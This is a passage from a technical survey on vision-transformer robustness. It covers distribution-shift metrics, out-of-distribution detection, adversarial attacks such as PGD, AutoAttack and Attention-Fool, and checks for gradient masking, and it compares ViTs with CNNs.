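| With module Q | 76.0 | 66.2 | 64.2 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| With module T | 70.0 | 59.5 | 57.5 | +2.0 | −4.7 |

Module P resembles module X in the previous section, since its whole gain comes from higher clean accuracy. Module Q helps specifically under shift. Module T has the same effective robustness as Q, but it is not worth using because the plain baseline is more accurate on both sets. Taori and colleagues call the last column relative robustness and say that effective and relative robustness should both be positive. Adversarially trained models showed the same pattern as T on a test of consistency across neighboring video frames. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points,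 but the relative robustness of the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5.

The retention ratio still partly depends on clean accuracy. On this line it equals 1.11 − 20.2/x, which rises with clean accuracy x, so it is 0.845 for the baseline and 0.854 for module P even though both lie on the line. Readers also need to check which quantity a paper reports, because *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) uses the name "effective robustness" for the ratio. In its experiments, the ratio rose during training while the measure defined by Taori and colleagues fell.

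No single line fits the relationship between clean accuracy and ImageNet-A accuracy. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, and above that level each extra point of clean accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The ImageNet-A gain that accompanies a tiny clean gain can therefore look like robustness. *Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis* (2024) proposes an attention layer called RPC-Attention, which raised clean accuracy by 0.10 points and ImageNet-A accuracy by 0.94 in a ViT-Base-sized model. At eight to one, the clean gain alone would predict an ImageNet-A gain of 0.8 points. This calculation is rough, because Taori and colleagues measure clean accuracy on the 200 shared classes and a tenth of a point is within sampling error, but it suggests that little of the ImageNet-A gain comes from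 robustness added by the layer.

### What raises accuracy under shift

Hendrycks and colleagues considered architecture a promising way to improve robustness. Replacing ResNet-50's blocks with a newer design, Res2Net, raised its ImageNet-A accuracy from 2.17 to 14.59 percent, a larger gain than from any data augmentation they tried. Larger models also do better, with DeiT-tiny, DeiT-small and DeiT-base scoring 7.25, 19.1 and 28.2 percent. But these are raw accuracies, and better architectures and larger models are also more accurate on clean images. When Taori and colleagues accounted for clean accuracy, changing the architecture made little difference. The models they tested predate the ViT, so the result may not hold for transformers.

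Ponnock tested the role of attention in a ViT by changing it while keeping the training images fixed. The models were ViT-S networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. One group started from the weights of a teacher network trained without labels, and was then fine-tuned. Another started from random weights and learned to copy only the teacher's attention maps. These models copied the maps nearly perfectly, ending up on average 97 times closer to the teacher's attention than the fine-tuned models. Yet they kept a smaller share of their accuracy on shifted images than the fine-tuned models did.

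Much of that deficit came from stopping training too early. When Ponnock let the students finish their training schedules, the gap in retention ratio fell below the preset threshold of 0.01 for two of the three random seeds, although the attention maps hardly changed. Ponnock then added a penalty that made different tokens attend to different places. The penalty shifted this property of attention by half the difference between the two groups but had no detectable effect on robustness at equal clean accuracy. The experiment covers one small architecture and one teacher, and only 15 of the 100 classes appear in ImageNet-A, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, a more sensible-looking attention map is evidently not enough to show that a module helps under shift. The comparison also has to account for how far each model has trained.

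Changing only the training data can have very large effects. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) reports that pre-training on Instagram images cut the ImageNet-R error of a large CNN, ResNeXt-101, from 57.5 to 24.2 percent. Instagram has many artistic renditions, which ImageNet's collectors deliberately excluded, so the pre-trained model had probably seen images like those in ImageNet-R. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million images in the ImageNet style, hardly helped on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-A, however, Hendrycks and colleagues found that pre-training on the same collection raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.17 to 11.41 percent. The benefit seems to depend on whether the extra images resemble those in the test.

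Adding more training images does little by itself to improve effective robustness. Taori and colleagues trained models on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet's images per class, and separately on as few as 125 of its classes. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 did not change. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, while a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes reached 2.1.

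*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) extends the comparison to 55 pre-trained models, the largest of which has a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image-text pairs. Some had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, but none exceeded 1.80 points on ImageNet-V2. This may be because web collections contain many drawings, while the photographs in ImageNet-V2 are like those in ImageNet, only slightly harder. Even a large pre-training set may not make a model robust after fine-tuning (*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, 2024).

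The effect of language is harder to isolate because models such as CLIP learn from captions and also see far more varied images than an ImageNet classifier does. Separating the two factors requires training on the same images twice, once with captions and once with class labels. The results on ImageNet-V2 still show that training on two billion captions does not make a model robust to every distribution shift. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) similarly found that clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet well, across ViTs, CNNs and several kinds of pre-training.

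Measured accuracy also depends on which part of a ViT feeds the classifier. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) finds that the final layers deteriorate more than intermediate ones when the new data differ from the pre-training data. Under a large shift, the most useful features come from inside the feed-forward network of an intermediate layer. An encoder may therefore retain useful information that a classifier on its last layer does not use.

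An added module's gain can be compared with the gain from changing only the training recipe. *MixPro* (2023), a data augmentation method, raised DeiT-S from 19.1 to 22.4 percent on ImageNet-A with no change to the architecture. The modified attention layer in *Elliptical Attention* (2024) raised a smaller DeiT from 7.33 to 7.63 percent, a difference of about 22 images. According to the paper, the layer is not designed for test data that differ substantially from the training data. Some scores reflect both a recipe and a module. Among models trained without extra data, the highest effective robustness that Taori and colleagues found on ImageNet-R was 22.7 points. That model had both a feature-denoising block and adversarial training, so its score cannot show how much the block contributes.

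### Recognizing that an image belongs to no known class

In all the tests so far, one of the model's labels is correct for each image. A deployed classifier will also receive images of objects that none of its labels cover, and ideally its confidence on these should be low. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O to test this, using 2,000 images from classes outside the standard 1,000. They chose images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to a known class.

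The test mixes the 2,000 ImageNet-O images with 10,000 ordinary validation images from 200 known classes and ranks them by the model's confidence (its highest softmax probability), lowest first. At each position in the ranking, precision is the share of images so far that are unfamiliar, and recall is the share of all unfamiliar images found so far. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is roughly the average precision at each unfamiliar image. If there were only two unfamiliar images, ranked first and fourth, the precisions would be 1/1 and 2/4 and the score about 75 percent. A random ranking scores 2,000/12,000, or 16.67 percent. ResNet-50 scores 16.20 percent, slightly worse than chance, which is expected because it was used to select the ImageNet-O images.

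Classification depends on which class gets the highest probability, while detecting unfamiliar objects depends on how that probability compares across images. A module could lower the model's confidence on unfamiliar objects without changing any labels, or correct labels with little or no improvement in how images are ranked by confidence. For example, adding Squeeze-and-Excitation, which reweights a CNN's feature channels, raised ResNet-152's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 6.05 to 9.35 percent but its AUPR on ImageNet-O only from 18.00 to 18.65.

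Median-of-means attention, from *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation* (2022), shows the opposite pattern. It computes attention over random subsets of the tokens and uses the subset with the median score. In a small ViT, it raised detection AUPR from 18.31 to 28.08, while accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 37.13 to 36.92 percent. The size of the detection gain needs confirmation because some of the paper's baselines are oddly weak. Its DeiT scores 0.73 percent on ImageNet-A, a tenth of what Hendrycks and colleagues measured for DeiT-tiny.

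A detection gain can also depend on the baseline's design. With four iterations in the first layer, RPC-Attention raised AUPR by 1.9 points in a ViT that uses the same matrix for queries and keys. In a standard ViT, which uses separate matrices, the same setting raised AUPR by 0.2 points, and accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 32.41 to 32.23 percent.

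## Attacking a vision transformer and checking that the attack works

Benchmarks for noise and distribution shift consist of fixed images, so everyone who runs a given model on them should get the same accuracy. Robust accuracy also depends on how well an attack searches for harmful perturbations. To judge a claim about a new module, a reader needs to know how the search works and how to recognize when it has failed.

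### From one gradient step to many

A white-box attack uses the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the image. The loss is usually the cross-entropy that training minimizes, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to the correct label y. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise this loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy takes a single step:

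x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)).

FGSM moves each pixel value by the full budget ε, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative. For three pixel values with gradients 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 and a budget of 4, the changes are +4, −4 and +4, and the predicted rise in the loss is 4 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 3.2. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other perturbation within the budget could raise it more.

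The loss of a real network is curved, so the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide even a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) ).

Here η is the step size, and the projection P moves any pixel value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a pixel has the value 100, the budget is 4, the step size is 2, and the search starts at 101. If the gradient is positive twice and then negative, the pixel goes to 103, then to 105, which P reduces to 104, and then to 102. Researchers often run PGD from several random starting points within the budget. If any of these restarts changes the label, the attack has succeeded on that image.

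### The four parts of AutoAttack

With PGD, the researcher must choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) removes these choices by combining four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adds momentum to PGD and adjusts the step size automatically. Each iteration first computes an ordinary PGD step z, and then mixes it with the previous movement:

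x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + 0.75 (z − x⁽ᵏ⁾) + 0.25 (x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) ).

The step size starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. In a run of 100 iterations, the algorithm checks progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far. The search therefore covers the permitted range broadly at first and refines the best point later.

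The two versions of APGD differ in their loss. The first uses the cross-entropy, which fails on very confident models. Its gradient with respect to the logits (the class scores before the final softmax) is p_y − 1 for the correct class and pᵢ for every other class i, and all of these approach zero as p_y approaches 1. With logits of 10, 4 and 1, and the first class correct, 1 − p_y is about 0.0026. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes no predictions, but 1 − p_y falls to about e⁻⁶⁰⁰. 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD stops moving.

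The second version uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR),

DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ ),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example it equals −(10 − 4)/(10 − 1) = −0.67 both before and after the multiplication, because the factor of 100 cancels. It becomes positive when the model's label is wrong. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at one particular wrong class at a time, and tries the nine with the highest scores.

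The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, and succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, querying the model up to 5,000 times.

The attacks complement one another because they fail on different models. The table shows accuracy under each attack for CIFAR-10 defenses by Pang et al., Atzmon et al. and Xiao et al., and for an ImageNet model that Engstrom et al. trained adversarially. The last column shows the robust accuracy that the original papers reported.

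| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Atzmon | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Engstrom | 63.4 | 31.0 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 46.8 | 27.6 | 33.4 |

If tested with cross-entropy alone, the first model would appear to have 89.5 percent robust accuracy, when the true value is zero. FAB fails completely on the third model, where the gradient-free attack is the strongest of the four. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. They measured lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defense, since an attack designed for a particular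 model may still find more adversarial examples.

### How far undefended ViTs fall

An undefended vision transformer has essentially no robust accuracy at the usual budgets. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) ran six white-box attacks on ViTs and CNNs, each on 1,000 images that the model had labeled correctly before the attack. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, APGD, the momentum iterative method (MIM), the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W), which looks for very small perturbations, and backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces unusable gradients with approximate ones.

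The table gives the percentage of these images that each model still labeled correctly. BiT is a large CNN pre-trained on the same kind of data as the ViTs.

| Model | Clean accuracy | FGSM | BPDA | MIM | PGD | C&W | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 98.9 | 39.5 | 20.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-L/16, CIFAR-10 | 99.1 | 56.3 | 28.7 | 5.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 80.3 | 23.1 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
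| ViT-L/16, ImageNet, 512-pixel input | 85.4 | 29.8 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BiT-M-R152x4, ImageNet | 85.3 | 60.9 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Two conclusions that FGSM alone would suggest do not hold under APGD: that ViT-L/16 keeps more than half of its accuracy on CIFAR-10, and that BiT is about twice as robust as the ViTs on ImageNet.

Mahmood and colleagues included BPDA to check for gradient masking, where the gradients fail to guide the attack to harmful perturbations that exist. BPDA was weaker than PGD on every model, so the ordinary gradients were evidently good enough. The robustness measurements of zero are stronger evidence, because masking can only raise measured robustness above its true value, which is impossible when the measured value is zero.

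This 2021 study used the usual budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but its ImageNet budget was 0.062, or about 16/255, which is four times the usual one. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) attacked three ViTs with a budget of only 2/255, and PGD succeeded on at least 99.8 percent of images from ImageNet-V2. Any perturbation within 2/255 is also within 4/255, so the result also holds at the usual ImageNet budget. FGSM succeeded on at least 99.7 percent, which is hard to reconcile with its 70 to 77 percent success rate against ViTs on ImageNet in the 2021 study, at eight times the budget. A large single step can overshoot, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

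Silva and colleagues also attacked the models without using labels. One version of their attack pushed the image's final embedding (the vector that the encoder passes to a classifier or another system) away from its original value. It succeeded on 96.5 to 98.1 percent of images. Because the attack doesn't depend on a task, the same perturbation can also disrupt captioning, retrieval, segmentation and depth estimation when they share the encoder.

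### Why little gradient reaches the attention weights

An attack designed for CNNs can make poor use of attention. An altered patch changes both the values that self-attention averages and the weights it uses. The gradient through the weights passes through the softmax, where it can become very small.

With two tokens, the weight on the first is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the first token's score minus the second's. The slope of p with respect to s is p(1 − p).

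| Score gap s | Weight on first token | Slope p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.999955 | 0.000045 |

At a gap of 10, the gradient is more than 5,000 times weaker than at equal scores, and the softmax is called saturated. Large changes in the gap can still shift the weights. Lowering the gap from 10 to 9 reduces the first token's weight by less than 0.0001, but lowering it to 0 halves the weight, and lowering it to −10 gives nearly all the attention to the other token. The gradient reflects only the negligible effect of the first small change, so an attack that follows it makes other changes instead.

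Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, measured the imbalance in trained models. For one attention head with input X and attention weights A(X), the gradient is, in simplified notation,

[ (∇A(X)) X + A(X) 1 ] W_V,

where W_V is the matrix that produces the values and 1 is a matrix of ones. The first term describes the effect through the weights, and the second the effect through the values. In the first six layers of five ViT and DeiT models, the median ratio of the first term to the second was between 0.027 and 0.066. The path through the weights thus typically carried 15 to 37 times less gradient. The measurement used a single image, but the ratio was similar across all five models.

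Lovisotto and colleagues then asked when one altered token can capture the attention of all the others. In a simulation with random inputs, the perturbation needed was smaller when the query and key matrices had larger entries, when the input vectors were longer, and when the mean of the inputs was further from zero. When the mean is far from zero, the queries form one cluster and the keys another, so moving a single key toward the queries makes it the best match for nearly all of them. Trained ViTs appear to meet these conditions. In the first layer of ViT-B, the largest singular value of the combined query and key matrix, which measures how much the matrix can amplify an input, rose from 0.80 before training to 60.96 after it.

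### Attacking the scores before the softmax

Attention-Fool, the attack that Lovisotto and colleagues built on this analysis, bypasses the softmax by acting on the scores themselves. With B = QKᵀ/√D for one head, it adds to the cross-entropy the loss

L_kq = (1/n) Σⱼ B(j, i*),

where i* is the token that the attacker controls and j runs over all n queries. Raising this loss raises every token's score for i*. Its derivative with respect to each of these scores is 1/n, no matter how saturated the softmax is. The attack normalizes the queries and keys so that heads are comparable. It then combines all heads and layers with a smooth maximum, log Σ eᴸ, which concentrates the effort on the heads that are easiest to redirect. A variant considers only the query of the class token, since the classifier reads its prediction from there.

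The test used adversarial patches, a threat model in which the attacker may set the pixels of one small region to any values but may not change the rest of the image. The patch measured 16 by 16 pixels and sat in the top left corner, where it covered exactly one ViT patch, or 0.5 percent of a 224-by-224-pixel image. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images after 250 steps of PGD.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | DeiT-T | DeiT-B | ViT-B | ViT-B, 384-pixel input |
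|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6 | 69.4 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 86.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 55.1 | 19.8 | 36.0 | 13.5 | 31.2 |
| Cross-entropy and class-token loss | – | 11.7 | 33.7 | 2.6 | 13.0 |
| Cross-entropy, with momentum | 49.0 | 1.5 | 16.8 | 3.1 | 13.2 |
| Both losses, with momentum | – | 0.0 | 13.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

Targeting the scores lowered the accuracy of every model in the table that uses attention. Momentum alone, a routine improvement unrelated to attention, lowered accuracy about as much on ViT-B and far more on the two DeiTs. Much of the original overestimate therefore came from ordinary weaknesses in the search. On the high-resolution ViT-B, adding the attention loss to the attack with momentum lowered accuracy further, from 13.2 to 1.9 percent, so the two changes are not interchangeable. On DeiT-B, the version of the loss that treats all queries alike slightly weakened the attack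 with momentum, raising accuracy from 16.8 to 19.3 percent.

The experiment also included the loss from Patch-Fool, another attack on attention, which is designed to raise the weights after the softmax. With the same patch position and optimizer, it left ViT-B at 17.5 percent and DeiT-B at 52.9 percent, making it much weaker than attacking the scores. Similarly, when Silva and colleagues used only the attention weights after the softmax, their attack succeeded on 83.5 to 86.4 percent of images, at least 10 points below the version that used the embedding. The weak gradient could be one reason, although the two losses also differ in other ways.

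Object detectors have the same weakness. DETR finds objects by feeding features from a CNN into a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues tested its larger version on 100 images, where it had a mean average precision (a standard detection score) of 54.4. A 64-by-64-pixel patch reduced this to 31.8 when optimized with cross-entropy alone, and to 2.1 when the attention loss was added. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) extends direct attacks on encoder attention to the detector DINO (unrelated to the training method of the same name). DINO uses deformable attention, in which each query attends to only a few positions, so the problem is not confined to attention across all tokens.

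The accuracy of undefended ViTs already falls to zero when an attacker may alter every pixel, so a specialized loss cannot lower it further. The gradient problem matters more where a standard attack leaves substantial accuracy, as with patches or with a model that has a defensive module. A module that sharpens attention could saturate the softmax further and appear robust only because the attack no longer gets useful gradients. Sharper attention can also make a model more vulnerable. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) found this for a layer that subtracts one attention map from another to cancel noise.

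### Realistic patches and query-only attacks

A patch in the corner of a digital image is an artificial threat, and newer work uses patches that someone could wear. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, adapted a method for attacking CNN detectors that simulates creases in fabric. They tested it on four ViT-B/16 models fine-tuned to tell pictures of people from other pictures. The patches made the models miss the person in 40 to 99.97 percent of cases. The most resistant model had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and the most vulnerable one with DINO. Cools and colleagues attribute such differences to pre-training, but they tested only one model for each kind of pre-training. The patches also covered 30 to 60 percent of the image, so some may have worked just by hiding the person. Comparing them with plain patches of the same size would show how much the adversarial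 pattern adds.

In the hardest setting for a query-only attacker, the model returns only its predicted label, without scores. Zhou, Shi and Wang (2024), in *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers*, designed AdvViT for this setting. It divides the image into the same 16-by-16 patches as the ViT and alters only the lowest frequencies within each one, which leaves far fewer values to search over. It also favors patches with a lot of texture, where people are less likely to notice the change. An improved version, AdvViT+, starts from a better general-purpose search. The table shows the percentage of 100 ImageNet images on which each attack succeeded within a fixed limit on the perturbation's overall size.

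| Attack | ResNet-50 | DeiT-T | DeiT-S | DeiT-B | Swin-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 67 | 24 | 11 | 21 | 16 |
| Sign-OPT+ | 67 | 68 | 45 | 46 | 34 |
| SurFree | 70 | 68 | 60 | 59 | 51 |
| AdvViT+ | 58 | 84 | 72 | 60 | 34 |

The choice of attack determines which model looks more robust. ResNet-50 fails six times as often as DeiT-S under Sign-OPT, but less often under AdvViT+. Zhou and colleagues conclude that earlier reports of robust ViTs may have reflected attacks designed for CNNs. Under the strongest attack on each model, the success rates are 70 percent for ResNet-50 and 72 percent for DeiT-S, a difference well within the sampling error for 100 images. But designing an attack around patches doesn't always help. SurFree, which ignores the patch structure, was clearly the best attack on Swin-S, a transformer that computes attention within local windows.

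Query-only attacks are a poor substitute for white-box attacks for measuring robustness. In Lovisotto and colleagues' patch experiment, ViT-B kept 49.8 percent accuracy under a gradient-free random search but only 0.1 percent under the best white-box attack.

### Signs that an attack has failed

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from one machine learning conference and found that seven owed their apparent robustness to a form of gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partly. They describe three causes. A defense may contain an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding. It may use randomness, so that each gradient reflects only one random draw, or it may run a long inner computation through which gradients vanish or explode. New attention layers can include any of these, for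 example a hard cutoff that discards tokens, a random choice of tokens, or an algorithm that runs for several iterations inside the layer.

Several simple tests can expose a failed attack. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, applied most of them to CNNs on CIFAR-10. The first two models in the table had adversarial training, one with PGD at a budget of 8/255 and the other with FGSM at 16/255. The remaining two are published defenses. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs.

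| Accuracy (%) | PGD training | FGSM training | Adversarial Interpolation | Feature Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 66.0 | 71.0 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 35.0 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 71.5 |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 17.0 | 88.5 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 73.5 | 67.5 |
| PGD, 16/255 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 61.5 |
| PGD, no limit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| SPSA, 8/255 | 39.0 | 1.0 | 73.0 | 67.0 |
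| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 27.5 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 39.0 |

Accuracy under attack should never exceed clean accuracy, but the FGSM-trained model's accuracy rises from 71 percent on clean images to 88.5 percent under FGSM at 16/255. Gomes plotted the loss of such models along the gradient direction and found that it rises steeply close to the image and then quickly falls, so a single large step lands beyond the peak.

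An iterative attack should do at least as well as a single-step one because it can adjust its direction at each step. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck. Gomes adds that it is also a warning sign if the iterative attack does much better. Switching from FGSM to PGD lowers the PGD-trained model's accuracy by 5.5 points and the FGSM-trained model's by 77. Undefended models show large gaps too, as the ViTs in the 2021 study did, so a large gap mainly indicates that the single-step result is worthless.

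Robust accuracy must reach zero as the budget grows. With a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform gray, to which the model can give only one label. With no limit, the attacker can replace the picture with one of another class. If some accuracy remains, the attack's search has failed. Adversarial Interpolation keeps 4 percent accuracy under unlimited PGD. Intermediate budgets are also informative, since doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers this model's accuracy by only 3.5 points, compared with 21.5 for the PGD-trained model.

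Black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. In Croce and Hein's results, the model by Xiao and colleagues fails this test. Square Attack reduces its accuracy to 20.4 percent, while the best gradient attack reduces it only to 32.3 percent. A related test samples random points within the perturbation budget, and Athalye and colleagues suggest using 100,000 or more per image. If the gradient attack could not change an image's predicted label, none of these points should change it either.

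Finally, more steps and more restarts should make little difference once the search has converged. But Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often levels off well short of the best achievable loss, so a flat curve may just mean that the attack is stuck. It is better to vary the step size, momentum and loss too. In the patch experiment, adding momentum took ViT-B from 13.5 to 3.1 percent after 250 steps, so plain PGD had not come close to the worst case.

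*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports results consistent with a working attack. Accuracy is 76.31 percent after one step of PGD and 43.65 percent after 20. Perturbations made on a different model leave accuracy at 59.17 percent, so this black-box attack is weaker than 20-step PGD, as expected. As the perturbation budget grows from 8/255 to 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, accuracy falls from 43.65 to 10.70, 0.49 and 0 percent. The random search also found nothing, but this is weak evidence because it used only 100 points per image.

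### Defenses that pass the tests and still mislead

An evaluation that fails any of these tests is unsound, but one that passes them all may still be unsound. The accuracy of the Feature Scatter defense falls to zero when the perturbation size has no limit, PGD does better than FGSM against it, and SPSA beats PGD by only half a point. Yet AutoAttack lowers its accuracy from 67.5 to 39 percent. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) gives another counterexample, a defense that injects random noise into the network. It shows none of the signs that Athalye and colleagues list, but it is vulnerable when the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

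Attacks can also overestimate the robustness of deterministic models. Many attack losses are a difference of two terms, such as the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. If one term has a much larger gradient, it determines the direction of every step, and the attack does little to optimize the other. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) found this imbalance in four defenses that passed the usual tests.

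The training recipe alone can have a similar effect. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM perturbations that started from large random offsets. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was zero. When they added a high level of label smoothing, which trains the model toward less than full confidence in the correct class, accuracy under the same attack rose to about 75 percent, although the model was still vulnerable. The effect was much weaker when they trained on 10-step perturbations. A paper that introduces a module together with a new training recipe could therefore report a large robustness gain that is only masking and is unrelated to the module.

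Gradient masking can occur in models that nobody tried to defend. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is so easy that a ResNet-20 gave the correct class a probability of exactly 1 after rounding, so the gradient at the first step of PGD was exactly zero on all 1,000 bubbles they tested. The DLR loss avoids this problem in principle but needs at least three classes, so they adapted it to two, and the attack worked again. They report the failure for CNNs, but it comes from rounding in the final softmax, which ViT classifiers also use. Counting how many gradient entries are exactly zero takes almost no computation and would have revealed the problem.

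## Comparing like with like: transformers against convolutional networks, and a model with and without a module

A working attack shows how robust a model is, but not whether that robustness comes from the architecture, the training data, the training recipe or some mixture of them. Research groups that held different things constant when comparing vision transformers (ViTs) with CNNs disagreed about which were more robust. The same problem can arise when comparing a ViT with and without an added module.

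### Four comparisons, four answers

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* found ViTs more robust to attack than CNNs. It compared publicly available models, trained in different ways, on 1,000 ImageNet images. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001 (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1), ViT-S/16 kept 48.1 percent accuracy, while ResNet50-32x4d, a variant of ResNet-50, kept 13.2 percent. But the ViT had about twice as many parameters (49 million against 25 million) and was pre-trained on the much larger ImageNet-21K, while the CNN was trained only on standard ImageNet. The budget was also only about a sixteenth of the usual 4/255. At 0.01, which is still below 4/255, no model kept more than 0.1 percent accuracy.

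Mahmood and colleagues reduced the accuracy of undefended ViTs and CNNs to zero with their attacks and concluded that the two are equally vulnerable. Their perturbation budget on ImageNet was 62 times larger, so the two findings are compatible. ViTs can withstand very small perturbations better than CNNs and still have no robust accuracy at the budgets researchers normally use.

Mondal and Jagtap note that early claims for the robustness of ViTs often came from comparing large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller CNNs. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compared two models of similar size, DeiT-S (22 million parameters) and ResNet-50 (25 million). Both were trained on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and their clean accuracy was almost identical, at 76.8 and 76.9 percent. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget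 of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1 percent accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8 percent, a gap of 4 points instead of 35. At 4/255, both fell to zero. With adversarial training, the two models tied at 35.5 percent once ResNet-50 used the transformer's activation function, GELU, instead of its own.

However, DeiT-S still did better than ResNet-50 on shifted and corrupted images. Bai and colleagues tried to close the gap by changing how ResNet-50 was trained, and by training each model to imitate the other's outputs.

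| Model and training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual CNN recipe | 76.9 | 3.2 | 8.3 | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S recipe | 76.3 | 4.5 | 8.2 | 55.6 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 52.3 |
| ResNet-50, imitating DeiT-S | 76.7 | 5.2 | 9.8 | 54.2 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 12.2 | 13.0 | 48.0 |
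| DeiT-S, imitating ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 49.3 |

The paper labels the last column mCE, but it is probably the plain average error, since the mCE of a standard ResNet-50 is 76.7. Bai and colleagues concluded that the transformer's architecture, rather than its training, gives it the advantage. The table supports this only in part. A better training recipe closed more than half the gap on ImageNet-C and on Stylized-ImageNet, a test set of images with altered textures. It closed only a third of the gap on ImageNet-A, but the way that test set's images were selected puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage.

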